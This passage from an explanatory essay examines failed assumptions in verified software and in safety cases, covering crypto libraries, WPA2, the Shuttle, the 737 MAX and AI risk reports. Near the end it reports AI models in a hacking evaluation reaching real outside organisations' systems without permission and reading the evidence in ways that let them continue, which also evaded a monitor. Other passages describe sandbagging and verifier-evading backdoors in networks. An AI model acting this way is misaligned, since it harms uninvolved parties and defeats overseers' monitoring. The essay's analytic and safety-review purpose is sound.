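The faults described so far were at the edges of the proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code, but four were in the specifications and proofs.

*We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, explains three of the four. ("CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen, which develops libcrux.) One was a rounding mistake in the specification of a function that divides by a power of two. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program adds N/2 before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, the right amount for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. When the divisor was 2, the smallest power used, the specification turned an input of 0 into 832 instead of 0. The code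 rounded correctly, so it didn't match its specification.

A proof should have exposed the disagreement, but the build system accepted the proofs of some modules without checking them. For the same reason, nobody noticed a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. The project's documentation listed these modules as verified.

On the day this criticism appeared, Cryspen's chief research scientist defended the company's methods in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), writing that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. In the three cases that Symbolic Software describes, the program did give the right answers, so users came to no harm. But nobody had established the guarantee for those modules, and users who read "verified" had no reason to suspect this.

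Bhargavan also describes the bugs found in HACL*, an older library with about 135,000 lines of code generated from proved sources. In nine years, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved supporting code, about 1% of the total. These figures come from one of the library's developers, but they match what Yang and colleagues found in CompCert.

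### Real numbers and computer numbers

People who verify neural networks usually want to prove robustness, for example that no small change to an image alters the label the network gives it. Their proofs typically treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round their results because they use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits.

Suppose the hospital shuttle's software multiplies its braking command by

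16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

With real numbers the multiplier is 1, and one can prove that the shuttle brakes. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) they can represent only every second whole number. The computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, so when it subtracts 16,777,216 the multiplier becomes 0 and the shuttle never brakes.

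The order of the steps matters too. If the same computer works out 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1, it gets 1. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel, and the order can vary between machines, or even between runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can defeat real verifiers. They searched for inputs to an already trained network that contradicted a verifier's claim of robustness. They also built networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues attacked verifiers with a network that caused numerical errors in the optimisation software some verifiers use.

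Verifiers can avoid both problems by carefully tracking rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because these verifiers still bound the exact, real-number network rather than the one that runs.

They added backdoors controlled by sums like the one above to a network that reads handwritten digits. The network got 98.11% of test images right with a backdoor closed and 0.11% with it open. One backdoor was open when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and closed when it handled ten at once.

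Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations and counted a success only if the verifier detected the backdoor every time.

| What opens the backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| A change in numerical precision | 10 of 10 |
| A change in the order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| A change in the order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| A change in the order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

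The hardest version never opened in any of the eight computing environments tested, so the verifiers had missed a possible behavior that nobody had observed. All the networks in the table had also been sabotaged. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker could get a dangerous network past these verifiers, but not how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary one. Jia and Rinard's search is more worrying in this respect because it didn't require tampering with the network.

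Whether the assumption was hidden depends on the reader. The definition of the problem describes a network as a function of real numbers, which any mathematician would take to mean exact arithmetic. But Jia and Rinard complain that the developers of many verifiers model floating-point arithmetic inaccurately without thoroughly discussing the consequences. An engineer who saw that a network was "verified" might not realise that the result was about a slightly different network.

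Szász and colleagues expect that a practical verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the number format and the order of operations. Its guarantee would then apply to one computing setup and might stop holding after a software update. Another option is to verify the program code itself. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), tools that do this work poorly on large networks, so engineers go back to assuming exact arithmetic or rely on testing alone.

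### A proved Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges a few messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret. In 2017, other researchers showed that an attacker within range could replay one of the messages and make the phone install the same key again. Reinstalling the key reset a counter meant to make each packet's encryption different, so the attacker could decrypt some of the traffic.

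The theorem was still true because the attacker never learned the key. But security also depended on each device installing a key only once, and the proof's model did not describe when a device installs a key or what happens if it installs the same key twice.

### Where the faults lay

The studies of CompCert, the three distributed systems, lean-zip and the two cryptographic libraries found 39 faults, not counting some crashes in CompCert. Of these, 31 were in unproved code or tools, and 8 in specifications, models or the text of proofs. Fonseca and colleagues count Verdi's memory problem among the faults in unproved code. No one found a mistake in working code that a completed proof covered.

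By definition, code with a valid proof can violate the proved property only if an assumption is false. But the assumptions could have been so wrong that the proved code failed as often as any other code. That did not happen in CompCert or the distributed systems, even though the researchers searched the proved parts hard for bugs.

The sample is small. Researchers pick systems in which they hope to find faults, and a search that finds none makes a less interesting paper, so the counts can't show how common such faults are. Still, every one of these systems relied on something that turned out to be faulty. The 5% doubt about the shuttle's assumptions in the earlier calculation would be far too low for software of this complexity. But a failed assumption often had only a small chance of causing harm, because many of the faults appeared only with a forged file or a server that had fallen far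 behind.

The next table shows which of the failed assumptions the developers had written down. "In general terms" means that they had identified code as unproved or trusted without listing what it had to do.

| Assumption that failed | System | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| The front end reads C correctly | CompCert | In general terms |
| Operations overwrite only the listed registers | CompCert | Yes |
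| Each message arrives exactly once | Chapar | Yes |
| One read returns a whole request | Verdi | Apparently not |
| The program doesn't run out of memory | Verdi | No |
| Lean's runtime is correct | lean-zip | In general terms |
| Someone has checked the proofs marked "yes" | libcrux | Yes |
| Arithmetic is exact | Neural-network verifiers | Yes, in the definition of a network |
| A device installs each key only once | WPA2 | No |

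Several assumptions failed even though they were written down, and Chapar's developers had written theirs in mathematical form. A tester can use a statement as broad as "the runtime is correct" to choose which files to search, but not to decide what to look for in them.

### Whether the lists guided the testers

Some testers started from the proof's assumptions. *Keel* (2026) describes a program, proved correct, that checks certificates inside an operating system. Its developers fed it about 64 million damaged certificates to test whether the compiled code behaved in real memory as their model predicted. They found no crashes or memory errors, while the same tests exposed at least five bugs in a rival program that had not been proved correct. Szász and colleagues also started from a stated assumption, that arithmetic is exact, and designed their backdoors to violate it.

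Fonseca and colleagues worked out each system's assumptions from its code and documentation, then looked for ways to break them. They later built automatic tests for the unproved parts. These tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but that result makes them look more effective than they are, because the researchers designed them after finding the bugs.

Other testers found bugs without a list of assumptions. The tester of lean-zip removed all the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent would not know the code had proofs and give up early. The agent still found the bugs in the archive code and the runtime. Csmith's designers targeted the middle of the compiler, which is the proved part of CompCert, but they also found bugs in the front end. None of these studies measured how much a list helps, because none compared testers with and without one.

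Stating clearly which parts of a system are unproved can help users as well as testers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how engineers compile the core of their reactor-safety software with CompCert. They strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions, which they can do only because its developers identified them.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding errors in specifications. Testers who ran libcrux could not have noticed the wrong rounding constant in its specification, because the program used the right one. Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking the program on purpose to see whether the proof still succeeds. When their tool made random changes to three IronFleet functions, it rediscovered the gap about duplicate requests after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function. They had first found the gap by studying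 the system, and they had to tell the tool which functions to change. Symbolic Software found the errors in libcrux's specifications by reading them.

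## Whether reviewers find the faulty assumptions

Fuzzers can't test most safety arguments, so somebody usually has to notice a wrong assumption by reading. The benefit of writing assumptions down therefore depends on how often readers notice the wrong ones.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case is about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. A model with such goals is called misaligned. DeepMind argued that even if Gemini were misaligned, it could not cause severe harm, for two reasons:

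- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about its own circumstances and can use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The argument is valid, but DeepMind's tests bear only on the second premise. If the first premise is false, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, however badly Gemini did on the tests.

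*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. The conditions were good for an audit because the team included experienced safety engineers and DeepMind had been unusually explicit about its reasoning and some of its weak points.

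The reviewers focused on the first premise. DeepMind supported it by comparing AI systems with employees, claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Its diagram of the argument listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion.

They answered with two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop one damaging change to a powerful system, and nobody had to hide anything for that to happen.

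DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", and how well these examples work depends on the definition. The reviewers set their own threshold at $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of it. In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and even the CrowdStrike failure might not fit that description. Both cases were also accidents, whereas most of DeepMind's text is about deliberate scheming. But a misaligned model with the same access could make such a change on purpose, and it would need little stealth if the damage was complete within an hour.

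### What the description left out

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the safety case covered the language model alone or the model together with its memory, software tools and safeguards. The reviewers had to write their own description of the system, which has 11 components, including the people who assign tasks and approve the results. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model.

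The deployment setting was equally unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", but did not say whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. It also did not specify which teams would use the model, for what work or under what oversight.

These gaps matter because the system around a model can supply abilities that the model lacks. A prompt might contain facts about the model's situation that the model failed to discover in the tests. The software that runs the model might also combine many steps, none of which would set off an alarm, into a harmful sequence. The model could then fail every test of awareness and stealth while the whole system had enough of both to do damage.

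The tests were less varied than they seemed. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would realise that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers estimated that about three of the 11 were truly distinct. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get past an automated monitor.

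Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results gave "moderate confirmation" that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in deployment. Weak confirmation means the results were only slightly more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The reviewers gave no numbers because they thought any probabilities would be too subjective.

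### Stated and unstated flaws

The reviewers listed 20 specific doubts about the logic of the argument. DeepMind had already disclosed 10 of them without resolving them, including the possibility that the model had deliberately underperformed. DeepMind gave no reason to rule this out and did not estimate the risk, but still expected the safety case to hold for the near future.

The table divides the main flaws by whether DeepMind had stated the assumption behind them.

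| Assumption | In DeepMind's case? | Reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness | Stated | One ability, or neither, might be enough |
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | Stated | Little evidence, and counterexamples |
| The stealth tests reflect the skills needed in real use | Stated | Only partly established |
| The model did its best on the tests | Stated as a doubt | Never resolved |
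| Results for the language model also apply to the whole system | Unstated | Tools and memory can add abilities |
| Users and software will not supply the missing awareness | Unstated | Prompts and stored notes can supply it |

The reviewers found the flaws in the stated premises by looking for counterexamples and reading the sources DeepMind cited. One source, cited for the claim that a misaligned model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm, also discusses failures that don't require it. To find the unstated assumptions, the reviewers had to describe the system for themselves and compare their description with the tests. The list of stated premises could not have led them to the unstated ones, but DeepMind's clear account of the tests made the comparison possible.

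Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the case alone and noted any doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the later findings, and the more experienced reviewers had noticed more. But the team never followed up some of the early doubts, such as whether the ability to scheme is all-or-nothing.

The review shows that skilled readers with enough time can find serious gaps, including unstated ones. It can't show what share of the gaps they found, because nobody has a complete list. Bloomfield also helped develop Assurance 2.0, so the paper's favourable view of the method is not independent evidence that it works.

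### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published five reviews of risk reports by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic argues in these reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage Anthropic's work or that of other organisations. Near the start, METR sent Anthropic a checklist to confirm the assumptions it expected the argument to depend on. A checklist like this can catch an assumption the developer never wrote down, if the reviewers think of it. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

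An earlier version of this review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of them, and the published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. One remaining issue concerned the stated claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on a bad goal almost by instinct, with no complex reasoning to hide. It also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. Without this information, reviewers may spend their time on assumptions that hardly matter.

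METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and identifies two assumptions that Anthropic had not stated. Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results. This focus implied that the other parts of training could be ignored, and METR disagreed.

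The second was missing from Anthropic's list of claims that would have to stay true for its conclusion to apply to later models. METR thought the list should have included the claim that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, since another developer might have weaker safeguards. METR could connect this claim to Anthropic's discussion of sabotage at other AI developers elsewhere in the same report.

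METR rated Anthropic's reasoning on 15 claims about Opus 4.6 and found significant issues with eight. It still agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident without the model's service record, which was weeks of public use with no major incident.

A third review was more critical. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed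 based on the report's evidence alone.

METR therefore accepted the conclusion each time, even when it found the argument weak. The conclusions may well have been right, but starting from a developer's argument may also bias reviewers towards its conclusion, and these reviews cannot rule that out. To test for this bias, a second team would have to estimate the risk without seeing the developer's report.

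### What reviewers are allowed to see

Reviewers cannot find some faults by reading a public document. Anthropic told METR privately that its automated scan for training tasks that might encourage power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. It also disclosed problems with an experiment on covert sabotage, which made METR slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

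Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a claim of completeness. A reviewer can refute it by naming one important threat that Anthropic missed, but nobody can confirm it just by reading the report.

METR published two reviews of this report, written with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

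Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Readers can do little to check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion.

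In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR describes a similar limit in its pilot project with several companies. The companies could not block the main publication, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements, but METR says the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Reviewers can learn more by testing an assumption than by reading about it. Many of these safety arguments assume that a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result from three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring. Someone who only read a risk report would have been unlikely to find these vulnerabilities.

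### Commitments too vague to check

A reviewer can only refute a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussions of outside auditing have advanced further than the material to be audited, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute. This criticism applies less to Anthropic's numbered claims and DeepMind's diagram than to the industry as a whole.

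*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including whether each policy states the key assumptions behind the company's safety measures. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

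Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks, the kind most likely to be missing from a list of assumptions. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the policies also contain phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not how good the promises are or whether the companies keep them. A company that states a false assumption could therefore score better than one that checks its assumptions carefully but publishes nothing about them. The low scores show that outsiders have little to check, but they don't measure how often a check would find a fault.

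### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known example of false confidence in a safety case involves a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when escaped fuel touched a hot-air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

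Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case had become paperwork to confirm that belief.

BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Anyone who read its reports closely could have discovered this. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the Ministry's independent adviser, had failed to read the reports before supporting the work.

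Nimrod is therefore strong evidence that people may not audit a document even when they could. It is weaker evidence that a well-organised argument misleads careful readers, because this argument was poor and its official reviewer had not read it.

Haddon-Cave discussed how presentation can mislead, drawing on a 2008 article by Tim Kelly, who had helped develop a popular way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. Kelly warned of an "illusion of pictures", in which elaborate coloured diagrams make their creators and readers overconfident. The warning is notable because Kelly advocated such diagrams, but it was a professional's observation, not the result of an experiment.

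### Confirmation bias and the advocates' replies

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a broader criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour, which is confirmation bias. She says they should try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

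Psychologists have good evidence that people in general tend to test a guess with cases that fit it. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by suggesting other sets of three. Many suggested only sets that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was that the numbers had to increase, and only six students got it right at the first attempt. The others could have ruled out a wrong guess by suggesting a set that didn't fit it.

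Defenders of safety cases accept that the bias exists but think better practice can control it. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would start by looking for danger. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's approach when they reviewed DeepMind's argument, and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against parts of the original. In one, they questioned DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, citing its own finding that models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

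This answers much of Leveson's criticism, but only if someone other than the developer does the work. DeepMind had itself listed half of the reviewers' doubts and still concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. Developers who prefer testing have the same bias, since they can choose easy tests and explain away failures, but that doesn't make a biased safety case more reliable.

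### Experiments on readers

Few controlled experiments have tested how well people find faults in safety arguments. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined real safety arguments and found enough faulty reasoning to build a classification of common fallacies. They showed that such errors remain in finished documents, but they did not compare different groups of readers or ways of laying out the argument.

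The closest good experiment comes from medical publishing. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* to two kinds of training or to none, then asked them to review papers containing nine planted major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine in the first paper, and training had only a small effect on how many they found in later papers. Reviewers of safety cases often have more time and can work in teams, so they may do better.

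The benefit of a team depends on whether its members miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given fault, as in that experiment, and that six reviewers work independently. The chance that all six miss it is 0.71⁶, or about 13%, so the team should find about 87% of the faults.

Now suppose that half the faults are fairly easy to find and half are invisible to everyone. If each reviewer has a 58% chance of finding any given easy fault, the average is still 29%. Six reviewers would find almost all the easy faults and none of the others, or about 50% of the total, and a hundred reviewers would do no better. If unstated assumptions are mostly in the invisible half, a larger team would not help unless its members had different knowledge or could test the system.

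Researchers could measure this directly by planting faults in a safety case and giving versions of it to different groups of engineers. One group would receive the assumptions as a list, and another would receive the same assumptions scattered through plain text. Some of the faults would be false assumptions, and others would be conditions missing from both versions. The researchers could see whether the list helped readers find the false assumptions, and whether it made them less likely to notice the missing ones. They could also ask each reader how confident they were that the system was safe. Adding a third group that received a diagram would then test Kelly's warning about attractive diagrams.

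## Assumptions that failed in service

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, the best evidence about assumptions in real use comes from systems that failed. Investigators can often establish which assumption was false, whether anyone had written it down, and whether anyone had checked it.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011. It lost two vehicles with their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, which is about one loss every 68 flights.

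Before the first space shuttle was lost, people at NASA disagreed about the risk by a factor of 1,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

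If the engineers' figure had been right for every flight, NASA would have had about a 39% chance of losing at least two vehicles in 135 flights. Under the managers' figure, the chance would have been about one in a million.

Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, traced part of the disagreement over the Shuttle's reliability to how each side used experience from past flights. A safety officer at the launch site had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success had to be very close to 1. Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

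*Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal failed in one of its booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of these seals, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only after it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. Any erosion showed that engineers did not understand what was happening, so they could not rule out worse erosion on the next flight.

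That expectation was an assumption of stationarity, and NASA treated every safe return as further support for it. Feynman found that the standards for certifying a flight had gradually become less strict. Only 24 flights had returned safely before *Challenger*'s last launch. With that record, the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 9 on the chance of failure per flight, which does not support a figure of 1 in 100,000.

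Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA's safety analysts used 30 years of flight experience and their latest risk model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. Their study, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, was meant to help designers of future spacecraft understand the risk of a first flight. The Shuttle had become about 10 times safer since 1981, according to a news report reposted by the space-history site collectSPACE. The analysts put the risk on the last flights at about 1 in 90, so the risk on the early flights was roughly 1 in 10. Even the engineers had greatly underestimated this risk. At 1 in 10, NASA had about an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss.

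These later figures are also calculations, and analysts who know about two accidents are unlikely to leave out their causes. About a dozen years after the first launch, and after the loss of *Challenger*, NASA's formal risk assessments still gave figures many times lower than the retrospective ones. One explanation is that the assessments left out human causes of failure.

A follow-up paper, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), found that the risk also changed in steps rather than falling steadily as flights accumulated. It could rise, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. A safe flight in one year was therefore weaker evidence about the next year than it seemed.

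Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles fail much more often on their early flights than risk assessments predict. The assessments usually give the failure probability of a mature vehicle, whose engineers have already found and fixed many of its faults. Analysts who apply that figure to a first flight assume that this work is already done. Cross and Vesely instead base their estimate on the flight records of earlier launch vehicles.

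NASA calls the risks that such calculations miss "unknown and underappreciated." Unknown risks are those nobody has listed, while underappreciated risks are listed with too low a probability or too mild a consequence. Both Shuttle accidents resulted mainly from underappreciated risks. NASA knew about the eroded seals and knew that foam had fallen off the fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing.

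NASA analysts have proposed an allowance for these risks, which would require the calculated risk of a new vehicle to be below the permitted limit by a set margin. They choose the margin by comparing early and late risk in previous programmes. If a programme had many accidents, they can compare the failure rate in the first few years with the later rate. Otherwise, they use retrospective estimates of the risk at the start and end of the programme. The Shuttle's estimated risk was about ten times higher at the start than at the end. If a new vehicle had the same ratio and its designers calculated a risk of 1 in 500, an assessor would plan for about 1 in 50 on the first flight.

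The allowance is one way to quantify the row "nothing is missing from this list" in the hospital shuttle's table, but its value depends on which past programmes the analysts choose.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was much too high. Software called MCAS responded by repeatedly adjusting the tail to push the nose down.

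Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's analysis, and NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, lists four assumptions about the pilots:

- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
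- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the heavy forces on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for all its models. The assumptions were also consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that approved the aircraft. In its flight test guide, the FAA tells manufacturers to assume that the pilot "will take immediate action".

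Boeing checked the assumptions by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. A real sensor fault also sets off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016. It had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and left the hazard's rating unchanged.

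That rating was "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Under the usual certification rules, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one up to once in a billion. The assumption that pilots would respond in time therefore allowed the rest of the system to fail up to 10,000 times as often.

The NTSB compared the assumptions with what happened on three flights: the two that crashed and the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight. On that earlier flight, which had the same fault, the crew ran three checklists, switched off the motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the motor after the second activation, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling back on the controls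 to hold it level. The motor seems to have been on again shortly before the crash.

The NTSB concluded that the pilots responded differently on all three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". He added that the NTSB had not analysed the pilots' actions and that its findings were preliminary.

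Stating the assumptions made the error easier to find after the accidents but did not help beforehand, partly because the FAA was supposed to review assumptions that it had supplied itself. Reviewers are much less likely to question a premise that comes from their own rulebook. The NTSB therefore addressed its recommendations to the FAA, as the same process was still in use for other aircraft.

### A test environment with an open door

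AI companies test how well their models can hack by setting them exercises in closed, simulated environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which the environment was not closed. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they reached the real systems of outside organisations without permission.

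Safety depended on the environment being closed, because Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do without them. It later wrote that switching off the safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew that the connection was open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet would have exposed the problem sooner. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself.

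Irregular had also assumed that the name of a fictional company in one exercise did not belong to anyone real. It normally checks such names, but this time it missed a little-known website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* notes that these checks can also go out of date, because people register new web addresses all the time. Irregular now plans to document the assumptions behind each exercise with its customers and recheck those assumptions before each run.

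Anthropic discovered the error after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic started a review two days later and found the three incidents the next day. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed some runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, so the false statement had been in use for about six months.

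Searching the transcripts for harm was a slow way to discover that the environment had an open connection to the internet. The first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would probably have revealed the connection at once.

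The same misconfiguration affected tests that Irregular ran for OpenAI. Both developers relied on the same unchecked assumption, so uneventful tests for one were not independent evidence for the other that the environment was sealed.

Anthropic's first explanation also relied on a weak assumption, that the models' written reasoning showed what they believed. In July it said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, as they had written, that the systems were simulated. Anthropic revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers replayed parts of one model's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and says it should not have relied so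 heavily on their account of their beliefs.

One of Anthropic's monitoring systems had the same weakness. When the researchers ran it on that model's transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so its tests also had a gap in coverage. Most public information about the incidents comes from the companies involved, though Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

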